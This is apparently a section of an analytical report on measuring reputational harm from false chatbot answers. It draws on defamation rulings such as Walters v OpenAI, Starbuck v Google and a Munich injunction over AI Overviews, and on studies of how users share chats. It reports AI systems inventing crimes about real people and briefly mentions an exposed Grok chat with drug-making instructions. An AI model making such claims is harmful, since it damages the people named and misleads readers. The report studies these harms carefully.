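In June 2014 a recruitment consultancy in Leicester parted ways with an employee, Theedom, after accusing him of leaking confidential information to former colleagues and their new firm. Within days, a manager sent emails to 124 addresses at 102 companies, according to Swan Turton's *Clarification on serious harm in defamation claims Theedom v Nourish Training*. Theedom sued over the emails, and Fieldfisher's *Theedom v CSP Recruitment & Colin Sewell* reports that he proved serious harm by inference. The inference makes sense because people at those companies matter to anyone who works in recruitment, and a former employer's accusation of disloyalty is likely to put them off.

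*Sobrinho v Impresa Publishing SA* gives two good reasons not to treat readers' silence as proof that a statement did not affect them. A claimant will not want to spread the accusation by asking people whether they have read it, and those who now think badly of the claimant are unlikely to help.

A lack of evidence from readers counts more heavily against a claimant when the readers are few and the claimant knows who they are. The man in *MG v PJ* did not call any of the police officers as witnesses, and the court agreed that such limited publication "significantly constrained" what he could prove by inference. The judgment also cites *Peros v Nationwide News*, another Queensland decision, in which the judge allowed that grave words to a small audience may need no direct evidence of harm if the circumstances make the inference compelling.

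Public posts leave some record of their readers. In the case that Simkins describes, the judge treated likes, retweets, replies and video views as evidence of engagement when finding that five tweets and three videos had caused serious harm. A like shows that somebody noticed the post, though not necessarily that they believed it. A private AI answer leaves no such record, and the nearest equivalent is what the user typed next.

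### When courts assume that a statement spread

When people repeat a damaging statement, it can spread beyond its first recipients, which courts call the *grapevine effect*. *Sobrinho v Impresa Publishing SA* quotes a well-known description of how such statements "percolate through underground channels and contaminate hidden springs". A judge who counted only the original readers would therefore sometimes undercount the people the statement reached.

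Claimants can rarely trace this spread, so courts sometimes accept that it happened without requiring the names of the people it reached. The Queensland Court of Appeal quotes *Peros* for the point that "in an appropriate case" a claimant may rely on the grapevine effect and on the impossibility of knowing where a statement went. The argument is strongest when people are likely to repeat the accusation and nothing confines it to the first audience. A national newspaper story accusing a husband of violence meets both conditions.

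When the audience is closed or has no reason to pass a statement on, claimants need evidence that it spread. Solicitors Journal reports that the readers in *Tattersall* were a closed group of Facebook friends and that the judge saw no evidence of substantial republication. *The Grapevine Effect in Australian Defamation Law* uses *Rader v Haines*, in which parents received an email calling their son a thief, as its example of limited spread. Parents are unlikely to circulate such an email. In *MG v PJ*, the man argued that the protection notices might become known later and harm him further. The court quoted an earlier judge's description of a police record as one entry among hundreds of thousands, open only to authorised people or under a subpoena.

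Rolph explains that someone who publishes a statement is generally not liable when a third party independently chooses to repeat it, but may be liable if the repetition was a natural and probable consequence of publishing it. In *Palmer Bruyn & Parker v Parsons* (2001), a case in Australia's High Court, Justice Gummow wrote that the grapevine effect may show that repetition was such a consequence, but does not always do so.

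An evaluator has to separate two questions that courts often answer together. The first is the size of the *onward audience* (m), meaning the average number of further people who see an output because its first reader passed it on. Estimating it requires data on how often users reshare answers. The second is how much of the resulting harm to attribute to the model, since the user chose to pass the answer on. An estimate of total harm counts every further reader, regardless of who is to blame.

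### Credit files that nobody opened

American courts have considered false records that almost no one, and occasionally no one at all, had read. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report flagged him as a potential match for a name on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

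In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered claims from people whose credit files contained misleading alerts. It held that 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during the seven months at issue. By five votes to four, it held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages over the alerts, because TransUnion had not sent their files to any business in that period. The majority compared an unsent file to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

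The plaintiffs sued under a credit-reporting statute, not for defamation. The justices used defamation as a comparison to decide whose injury was real enough for a federal court.

The majority also refused to count the risk that TransUnion would send the remaining files later. Justice Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent about 23% of the class members' files in seven months. As a rough estimate, at the same rate and with the alerts still in place, it would have sent reports on about 1,430 of the other 6,332 people over the next seven months. The true figure might well be lower, since people who did not apply for credit in one period may be less likely to apply in the next. But it would be very unlikely to be zero, and an estimate of expected harm should include it.

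A federal appeals court went further in *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024). RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, gave a property manager a report that wrongly described Marco Fernandez as a possible match for the same government list. There was no evidence that anyone at the property had read and understood that part of the report. The court held that sending the report was not enough to establish reputational harm, and it overturned an order allowing Fernandez to sue on behalf of a class.

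The same could happen with a chatbot. If a false sentence about the roofer appears in the ninth paragraph of a long answer and the homeowner stops reading after the second, the evaluator should not count the homeowner as having seen it.

A false statement can do a lot of damage even if only a few attentive readers see it. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting agency, falsely told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a construction contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old whom the agency paid to check court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. Greenmoss's president learned of the report from the company's bank while discussing future financing. A jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985).

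The small audience hurt Dun & Bradstreet's defence. The subscribers had agreed to keep the report confidential, and Justice Powell took this as a sign that the report did not concern the public and so deserved less protection as free speech. The jury could therefore presume damage without proof, which makes the award poor evidence of how much Greenmoss lost. The case better supports a point Powell borrowed from a legal scholar, that actual damage is often impossible to prove even when the words and circumstances make serious harm almost certain.

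### Factors an evaluator could score

The reasoning in these cases translates fairly well into questions about a single answer. In the table below, g is severity, a is acceptance, r is the share of readers who could act on the claim, and n is the number of readers.

| Factor | Suggests less harm | Suggests more harm | Term it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A vague insult or an obvious opinion | A specific factual claim of serious wrongdoing | g |
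| Subject's situation | Little depends on this reader's trust | The subject's work or safety depends on it | g |
| Actual reading | The false part went unread | The reader saw it and understood it | n |
| Reader's connection to the subject | No dealings now or in future | About to hire, lend to or meet the subject | r |
| Prior opinion | The reader has already made up their mind | The reader has no other information | a |
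| Source | The reader knows it to be partisan or unreliable | The reader trusts it | a |
| Reader's role | A duty to investigate before acting | Free to act on belief alone | a, and sometimes g |
| Spread | A closed or confidential setting | Easy to pass on, with a reason to do so | m |

An evaluator should multiply these scores rather than add them. A sum would give a grave accusation a fairly high total even if nobody read it, when the right answer is close to zero. The judges in *Rader v Haines* said, in a passage that the Queensland Court of Appeal quotes, that "the gravest imputation will cause no harm if it has no impact".

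The false answer about the roofer would score high on most rows because it alleges a specific crime to a reader who is about to hire him and may know nothing else about him. It would score low only on audience size and perhaps on spread. The Facebook post in *Tattersall* is nearly the reverse. Dozens of people read it, but most knew about the quarrel and had little reason to change their minds.

No court has tested whether judges' assumptions about readers are accurate. "Inherent probabilities" are a judge's view of how people behave, and in most of these cases nobody measured what readers believed. The factors courts consider are therefore a good guide to what an evaluator should ask, though they are much less reliable for estimating the amount of harm.

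### Passing a threshold and adding up small harms

A court applying the serious harm test only has to decide whether harm passes a threshold. The trial judge in *Blake v Fox* called it "a threshold test", not an exercise in quantifying harm, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The size of the harm matters later, when the court sets damages.

A claim that fails can still involve real harm. The judge in *MG v PJ* thought the evidence could show "moderate harm" to the man's reputation among a handful of people, and an evaluator would be wrong to score that as zero. The standard of proof causes a similar problem. If a false answer has a 10% chance of costing the roofer a £50,000 contract, the expected loss is £5,000, but the roofer probably cannot show that serious harm is more likely than not.

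English law also does not let a claimant combine the harm from several lesser statements to show serious harm. Section 1 applies to "a statement" and "its publication", so each statement has to pass the test separately. In *Blake v Fox*, the Court of Appeal held each of Fox's three critics responsible only for harm among the readers of their own tweet. In the High Court case *Narinder Kaur v Laurence Fox* (2026), for example, Kaur sued over 40 tweets and videos, 18 of them allegedly libellous, and set out a separate case on serious harm for each of the 18. For her harassment claim, she relies on all 40 as a single course of conduct.

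A public post with 5,000 readers is one statement, and a court would consider its effect on all of them together. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives 1,000 homeowners the same false answer about a roofer in 1,000 private conversations, and each answer has a 5% chance of losing the roofer a job. The expected loss is 50 jobs, more than a year's work for a roofer who does 40 a year. If a court treated each answer as a separate statement, the roofer might fail to prove serious harm from any of them. An evaluator has no reason to separate the answers this way, and should add up the expected harm from all 1,000.

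## How courts have treated false answers from chatbots

In a defamation case, a court first has to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a publication if only one user sees it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about a false answer that ChatGPT gave in 2023, OpenAI argued that it does not. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the judge refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why.

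The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks OpenAI's objection is wrong. In *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he points out that defamation law has always covered communications to a single person, such as a personal letter, a phone call or a note on an ex-employee's job record. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, requires only communication "to one other than the person defamed".

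Some other American claims require a larger audience. Someone who sues over the disclosure of private facts, for example, must show "publicity", which means that the information reached the public at large or enough people to make it almost certain to become public knowledge. Volokh argues that a chatbot could meet even that standard by giving many users roughly the same false statement at different times. A web page is likewise public even though people visit it one at a time.

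The argument seems right, and none of the rulings discussed below contradicts it, but it overlooks cases where the only reader is the person the answer is about. If the roofer asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he is a convicted fraudster, there is no publication, because nobody else has seen the claim. An evaluator should also leave such answers out of any estimate of damage to reputation. This matters a lot because people who suspect that a chatbot is making false claims about them tend to ask it about themselves.

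### One reader who did not believe the answer

In 2023, Fred Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link and asked it to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after more questions it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and that he never published it.

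Walters sued OpenAI for defaming him to Riehl. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the judgment, so Walters would have had to overturn all three to win.

The first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI warns users in its standing disclaimers that ChatGPT can be wrong. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT also warned Riehl during the conversation that it had no internet access and no information about the period when the foundation filed its complaint. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The law professor Eric Goldman, who quotes the judge's order at length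 in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks it also mattered that Riehl did not believe the answer.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false statements. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how much care it took. Because Walters was a public figure, with 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of his show, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

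The third ground was damages. Walters conceded under oath that he had suffered no actual damage and was not asking for compensation. He could not get punitive damages because he had never requested a retraction. A court can sometimes presume damage from a serious accusation, but his admission contradicted that presumption.

An estimate of harm should ignore the second ground, since a false answer does the same damage whether or not its developer was careful. The other two grounds lead to the same result as the estimate would. Riehl's acceptance (a) was zero, so g × a was also zero, and the answer mainly took up 90 minutes of a journalist's time.

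This result does not carry over well to other readers. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokesmen, so Riehl was unusually likely to notice that the accusation was odd. He also had a professional reason to check it. A station manager who asked ChatGPT about Walters while considering him for a job might have had neither advantage. The case shows that a false accusation of embezzlement can be harmless, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

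### The 2.8 million users in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He first complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to a white supremacist. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 later outputs from its AI tools. These included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that these claims are all invented, and Google does not contend that any of them are true.

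On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. One of Google's main arguments was that Starbuck had not said who received the AI outputs or in what circumstances.

Starbuck had offered two kinds of evidence on this. He alleged that two people approached him in 2025 about things they had read in a Google AI tool. One, a woman, asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other "expressed belief" that he had taken part in the riot. He did not name either. He also alleged that false statements about him had gone to 2,843,917 unique users, a number that came from an answer by Google's own AI.

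Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the AI's number even though most of his complaint alleges that the AI constantly makes things up about him. This is a good objection, but Adams could not act on it yet. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the start of a Delaware case, the judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Adams thought it at least possible that the AI tracks its users, that it had counted them correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into giving the answer.

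Adams reasoned that if the number might be right, then people other than Starbuck had received something false about him. Somebody must also have received each of the 22 outputs. The recipients could have been Starbuck alone or could have included some of the 2.8 million users, and Adams had to prefer the second possibility because it favoured Starbuck. She concluded that he had adequately alleged publication to "some third parties to be identified later".

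She accepted the allegations about the two people who had approached him more directly. Each had described receiving a false statement from a Google tool, and that was enough to allege publication of what each had read. This supports Volokh's view that one recipient is enough, although Google had conceded for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

### Belief and distress

Google relied on *Walters* to argue that Starbuck also had to allege that somebody believed the outputs. Adams disagreed, because under Delaware law the test is whether a recipient would understand that a statement is defamatory, and the recipient does not have to believe it. She added that the Georgia judge had ruled after the two sides exchanged evidence, whereas the Delaware case had no evidence yet.

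So a plaintiff in Delaware can establish publication even if no reader believes the statement. A homeowner who reads that a roofer is a convicted fraudster understands the accusation, even if she then checks the court records and hires him. An evaluator can use a finding of publication as evidence that someone read the statement, but not to estimate acceptance, a.

Starbuck did not have to allege a lost job or contract either. Google argued that Tennessee law applied because he lives there, and that Tennessee courts do not presume damage. But those courts do accept humiliation or emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck said he feared that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he had not committed. He said the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, had made that fear worse, and that the FBI was investigating death threats against him. Adams held that these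 allegations were enough, and Google did not argue that they would fail under Delaware law.

An estimate of harm should include distress, but distress doesn't grow with the number of readers the way lost business does. It behaves like the distress term (q × d) in the earlier formula for sexual images. An answer that only Starbuck saw wouldn't damage his reputation further, but it could still frighten him, because he can't tell who else has received something similar.

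### What the Delaware ruling proves

Adams wrote in her ruling that she was not agreeing that Starbuck's allegations were true, and that he might later find it challenging to prove receipt. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that someone would eventually have to name the two alleged readers and question them under oath. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive.

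An evaluator should give the figure of 2,843,917 almost no weight. A language model can write an exact-looking number that isn't based on any count, and the opinion mentions no log or company document that supports this one. Even if the figure were accurate, it would cover everyone who received some falsehood about Starbuck, rather than everyone who received one of the 22 outputs. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from two outside readers, if their accounts are accurate, to more than two million.

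Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately engineered the chatbot to be biased against him also came from the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory. Adams called it sensational but declined to throw it out before seeing any evidence. The case can now proceed to discovery, where each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. There was no sign of an appeal or a further ruling by early December 2026. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot, but Claims Journal reports that he dropped that case, so it will produce no findings.

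### Cancelled contracts at Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence that readers acted on what they saw. Its complaint, *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), quotes a Google AI Overview, a summary shown above search results. The Overview described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit" from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, including high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The company says that no such lawsuit existed and that none of the sources Google cited mentioned one.

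The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancellations in late 2024 and asked the former customers why. The customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had *settled* a lawsuit with the attorney general, which differs slightly from the text in the complaint. Google may have shown different people different summaries, or the customers may have misremembered what they read.

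Wolf River alleges that one customer contacted it in March 2025 about the claims on Google, then cancelled a $150,000 contract even though its chief executive had assured the customer that the claims were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the allegation. In it, Volokh calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River seems to be a private company with evidence of real losses.

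If the account is accurate, a was effectively 1 for this customer, even after the person accused directly denied the accusation. The situation is almost identical to the roofer's, since the customer had a contract with the company, searched for its name and acted on the result.

The total is much less certain. Wolf River claimed that Google's statements had cost it $24.7 million in 2024, and by June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Futurism reports that the cancelled contracts were worth up to $150,000 each. At that price, it would take about 165 cancellations to reach $24.7 million and more than 700 to reach $110 million. If the claim is for lost profit, the number would have to be higher, because a company doesn't pay for panels it doesn't install. But cancellations leave out people who read the Overview before calling Wolf River and called another firm instead,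 and the company had no way to ask them about it.

Google denies defamation and told reporters that it acted quickly once it learned of the problem. No court has decided whether the Overview caused the losses. The only reported ruling is procedural. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No later development could be found as of early December.

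### A German injunction against AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making several false claims about two related publishing companies. In January someone had searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that does not mention them.

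Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German courts hold search engines liable for the pages they link to only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges declined to extend this protection to the AI Overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists their reasons: the Overview answered the question in its own words and structure, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the claims.

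The false answer in this case probably had a better chance than the others of reaching many people. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested the word for "scam" when someone typed the shop's name. A customer with no suspicions could therefore have reached the false summary by accepting a suggestion. But the judgment gives no number of viewers. The publishers used two emails with the Overviews attached and a printout of a results page to prove that Google had displayed them.

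The publishers didn't need more, because they wanted an order to stop, not compensation. The court asked whether the accusations were capable of seriously damaging the publishers' standing in business, which requires no evidence that any reader changed their mind. English courts used a similar test, based on the words and their tendency, before they adopted the serious harm test. The ruling is good authority on who is responsible for an AI Overview, but an evaluator can learn almost nothing from it about n or a.

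The case provides useful evidence about how long a false answer lasts. The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. By the time of the judgment the text had changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the business with the kind of dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because nobody could rule out that the old claims would return.

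The order is preliminary. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal, and there was no sign of a decision by early December. Other German courts have moved in a similar direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationally. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

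### Disclaimers

The courts in Georgia and Munich made nearly opposite assumptions about whether users check AI answers. The Georgia court reasoned that a reasonable user like Riehl, having seen repeated warnings, would check an answer before believing it. Google similarly argued in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich judges replied that the Overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

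The difference comes partly from the products. ChatGPT had told Riehl in the same conversation that it could not read the document he wanted summarised, while the Overview opened with an emphatic yes. The law also played a part, since the Georgia court considered one known reader and the Munich court considered users in general.

Google has made the same argument in the United States. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Mealey's, Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take the Overviews as fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in September the judge let part of the case continue. Keene now alleges that the false statements kept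 appearing until late September, about 16 months after the first ones in his complaint.

Goldman points out that if a general disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, there will be no more cases of this kind, because providers can put one under every answer. A disclaimer matters to an estimate of harm only if it changes what readers believe or do, and none of these courts measured that. An evaluator who sets acceptance at zero because the screen shows a warning is assuming that the warning always works, which has to be tested. The Wolf River customer is at least one alleged counterexample.

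Adams was the most careful, refusing to assume anything about Google's disclaimers until she knew what they said, how prominent they were, and whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them.

### Who can find out what a chatbot told other people

Outsiders cannot search for a private answer as they could for a post, because the only copies are normally on the user's screen and in the provider's records. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) adds that a generative model writes new text for each prompt, whereas older voice assistants retrieved fixed answers. Asking the same question again may therefore produce a different answer, so it doesn't show what a user saw earlier.

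The subject of a false answer may never hear about it. Wolf River found out because some customers who read the answer had already signed contracts and had to give a reason for cancelling. A roofer gets no such warning when a homeowner reads a false answer about him and hires someone else. So the people who sue are mostly those who had some way of finding out, such as activists who look up their own names or firms whose customers cancel contracts. The size of their claims is therefore a poor guide to the typical loss.

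An evaluator inside the company, or an outsider with access, could measure harm much better with the right records. The court cases suggest what those records should contain.

| Record | What it would settle | Where its absence matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and full answer, with the date and model version | What the user was told | Wolf River, where the customers' account differs from the quoted text |
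| A pseudonymous identifier for each user | How many different people received the claim, after removing the subject and the subject's lawyers | Starbuck, where nobody knows who prompted the 22 outputs |
| The warnings on screen with that answer | What the reader knew about its reliability | Starbuck and Keene |
| The part of the answer that was visible without a click | Whether the reader could have seen the false sentence | Any long answer or collapsed summary |
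| The user's later messages | Whether the user doubted the claim, checked it or planned to act on it | Walters, where this took sworn testimony |
| Complaints, and the date on which the claim stopped appearing | How long the exposure lasted | Munich and Keene |

Removing the subject's own queries can greatly reduce the count of false answers that reached other people. Suppose logs show 60 answers calling the roofer a fraudster. If 55 of them went to the roofer and his lawyer while they collected evidence, only five went to anyone else. Publicity creates a similar problem, because a news story about a lawsuit may lead thousands of people to ask the chatbot the same question. Those people are real readers, but they already know that the subject disputes the claim, so an evaluator should count them separately from people who asked before the story appeared.

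Logs end when the user closes the window, so they would not record that a customer cancelled a contract the next day. They are also full of private conversations, and exposing millions of users to count the readers of one false claim would not be justified. A provider could avoid most of this exposure by searching its own records for the subject's name, having a small team check a sample of the matches, and releasing only the totals. It would need to keep the records long enough to do this. If it deletes them after a month and the subject first hears about the answer after three, no one can determine how many people read it.

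## How often private answers reach other people

A homeowner who reads that a local roofer has a fraud conviction may well tell someone. That could mean one more person if the homeowner tells a partner, or up to 5,000 if they post a screenshot on the neighbourhood page. Courts can simply infer this grapevine effect, but an evaluator needs to quantify it as the onward audience (m), the average number of further readers per output.

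Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of conversations that users made public, and they have studied how posts spread on social networks. But they have little data on what share of ordinary answers users pass on to other people.

### Ways out of a chat

The most visible way private answers reach other people is the share link. Nolan (2026) explains in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that pressing the share button saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, which the user normally sends to one person or a small group. The recipient sees the question as well as the answer, and may notice that the question was leading or that the chatbot hedged.

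Screenshots often lose that context, since a user can crop out everything except the striking sentence. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) covers only screenshots of posts, but the motives it lists probably apply to chatbot answers too. People use screenshots to move content from one platform to another, to keep evidence of something that may disappear, to make jokes and to add their own comments. They also share some screenshots through private messaging networks, where researchers can't easily count them.

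Users can paste an answer into an email, a report or an online review, and the pasted text may not show that a chatbot wrote it. Spoken claims are even harder to trace. A homeowner who says over dinner that a roofer has a fraud conviction may not mention the chatbot, and no log records the conversation.

### Shared chats in search results

Sometimes an answer reaches more people than the user intended. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* describes a case from August 2025. Grok's share button created a link for the intended recipient, but it apparently also let search engines list the conversation, seemingly without users' knowledge. The BBC found nearly 300,000 Grok conversations on Google, and Forbes counted more than 370,000.

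ChatGPT had a similar problem a few weeks earlier, although its users had to opt in and saw a notice that their chats could appear in search results. Fortune (2025) reports that Google had indexed over 4,500 of these conversations. A researcher then scraped a far larger set, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. OpenAI removed the feature and called it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025). In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations. Anthropic told Nolan that it does not give search engines directories of shared chats, and that nobody can discover a link unless a user has shared it. The phrase soon stopped working, but many of the links still worked for anyone who already had them.

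The two ChatGPT counts differ by a factor of about 20, so such figures depend heavily on how thorough the search was. They also count each findable conversation once, whether it had thousands of visitors or none.

In all three cases, the users had already chosen to share the conversation with someone. Indexing gave these shared answers a larger potential audience but did not expose answers that users had kept to themselves.

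For some harms, the few people who find an indexed chat may be the ones likely to misuse it. For example, the BBC saw a Grok transcript with detailed instructions for making a Class A drug in a laboratory, and people searching for such instructions could have found it.

### Three collections of public conversations

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of them and Claude for only 946. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for each service's share links and then downloaded the pages. A link texted to one friend would rarely end up in a web archive, so the collection probably leans towards links that people posted in public. Only the 17,305 Perplexity conversations include counts of views and shares.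 Those counts could help estimate how many people open a shared link, but not how often users create one.

The second collection comes from X, where Grok replies in public. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, retrieved 182,707 threads containing 1,098,394 posts, from March to early October 2025. They dropped threads with fewer than two turns. They also recorded engagement, leaving out the first post of each thread because it usually attracts far more attention than the replies.

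| Average per reply | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Readers replied to Grok much less often than to people, but reposted it about as often. Its text therefore seems to spread about as well as a person's once it is public. But these replies were public from the start, so they don't show how users decide whether to share a private answer.

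The third collection, from *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), contains 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Many of these posts don't contain an AI answer, because people also use the forum to complain about updates or ask for help with logging in. The researchers excluded posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which removed many of the posts that hardly anyone noticed. They weighted the posts by votes and comments, but neither shows how many people read a post.

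Dai and colleagues interpret the posts as a record of what users found "worth posting about" at the time. Posts about programming with ChatGPT declined over the three years, possibly because the novelty wore off or because programmers moved to more specialised forums. Posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. A sharing rate measured in early 2023 might therefore be badly out of date, even for the same kind of question.

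### Why none of them gives a sharing rate

A sharing rate is the number of answers users shared divided by the number they received. These collections contain only some of the shared answers and no count of the answers received, so they can't be used to estimate the rate. It would be 1.4% if the 142,808 conversations in ShareChat came from a pool of 10 million, but 0.0014% if they came from 10 billion.

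A count of posts on the Reddit forum can't show how many people share answers, because it leaves out emails, text messages and other websites. The forum averaged 125 posts a day, or 875 a week. Yan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so the forum had about one post a week for every 800,000 users.

Shared conversations are also not typical of all conversations. The best comparison is WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for letting researchers log their chats, whether or not they ever showed them to anyone.

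| Measure | ShareChat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average exchanges per conversation | 4.62 | 1.61 |
| Average length of an answer, in tokens (word fragments) | 1,115 | 520 |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic | 2.9% | 6.05% |
| User replies that check or challenge the answer | 30.3% | 25.2% |

The first three rows come from Yan and colleagues, and the last comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026). Biswas and Lin counted only replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, and used a language model to classify those replies.

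It is reasonable to conclude that people share long, substantial conversations, although the two collections also cover different services and models. The evidence that people keep toxic conversations private is weaker. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) warn in *Trust No Bot* that WildChat's free access may have attracted people with sensitive or disallowed requests, so WildChat may be more toxic than ordinary use. Yan and colleagues also report that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from a website for trying out chatbots, has a toxicity rate of 3.08%, barely above ShareChat's 2.9%.

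Mireshghallah and colleagues made a comparison that is more useful for studying false answers. They sorted samples of conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT by the task the user had set. ShareGPT is an older collection of conversations that users chose to share. Explanation, information retrieval and writing code were much more common in the ShareGPT sample than in the WildChat sample. In WildChat as a whole, the most common task was writing stories, mainly because of a few heavy users.

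Whether shared chats overrepresent or underrepresent a harm therefore depends on the type of harm. An evaluator who studied only shared chats would probably see too few insults and sexual stories, but too many factual answers. A false claim about a roofer's criminal record is a factual answer, so it may be more likely than the average output to be shared outside the chat.

### Passing on AI text at work

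Workplace surveys come closer to measuring ordinary use. BetterUp, which sells coaching and training, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers for BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Of the employees surveyed, 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time and 40% said they had received it in the past month. Respondents' answers implied that it made up 15.4% of the work they received.

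None of these percentages measures s, the chance that a user shares a given answer. Suppose 100 employees each get 1,000 answers a year, and 53 of them pass on ten each. Then 53% of employees pass on AI text, but s is only 0.53% (530 of 100,000 answers).

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared the donated chat histories of 408 paid online study participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with what they had submitted to studies. Many had used AI on at least one submission, but far fewer had used it on a substantial share of their submissions, and a small group accounted for most of the cases. The people who commissioned the studies approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions.

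This is the best of these designs because it includes the submissions that contained no AI text. But it measures how many submissions came from AI, not s, the share of AI answers that went to someone else. Researchers could calculate s from the same donated histories, at least for text that workers pasted.

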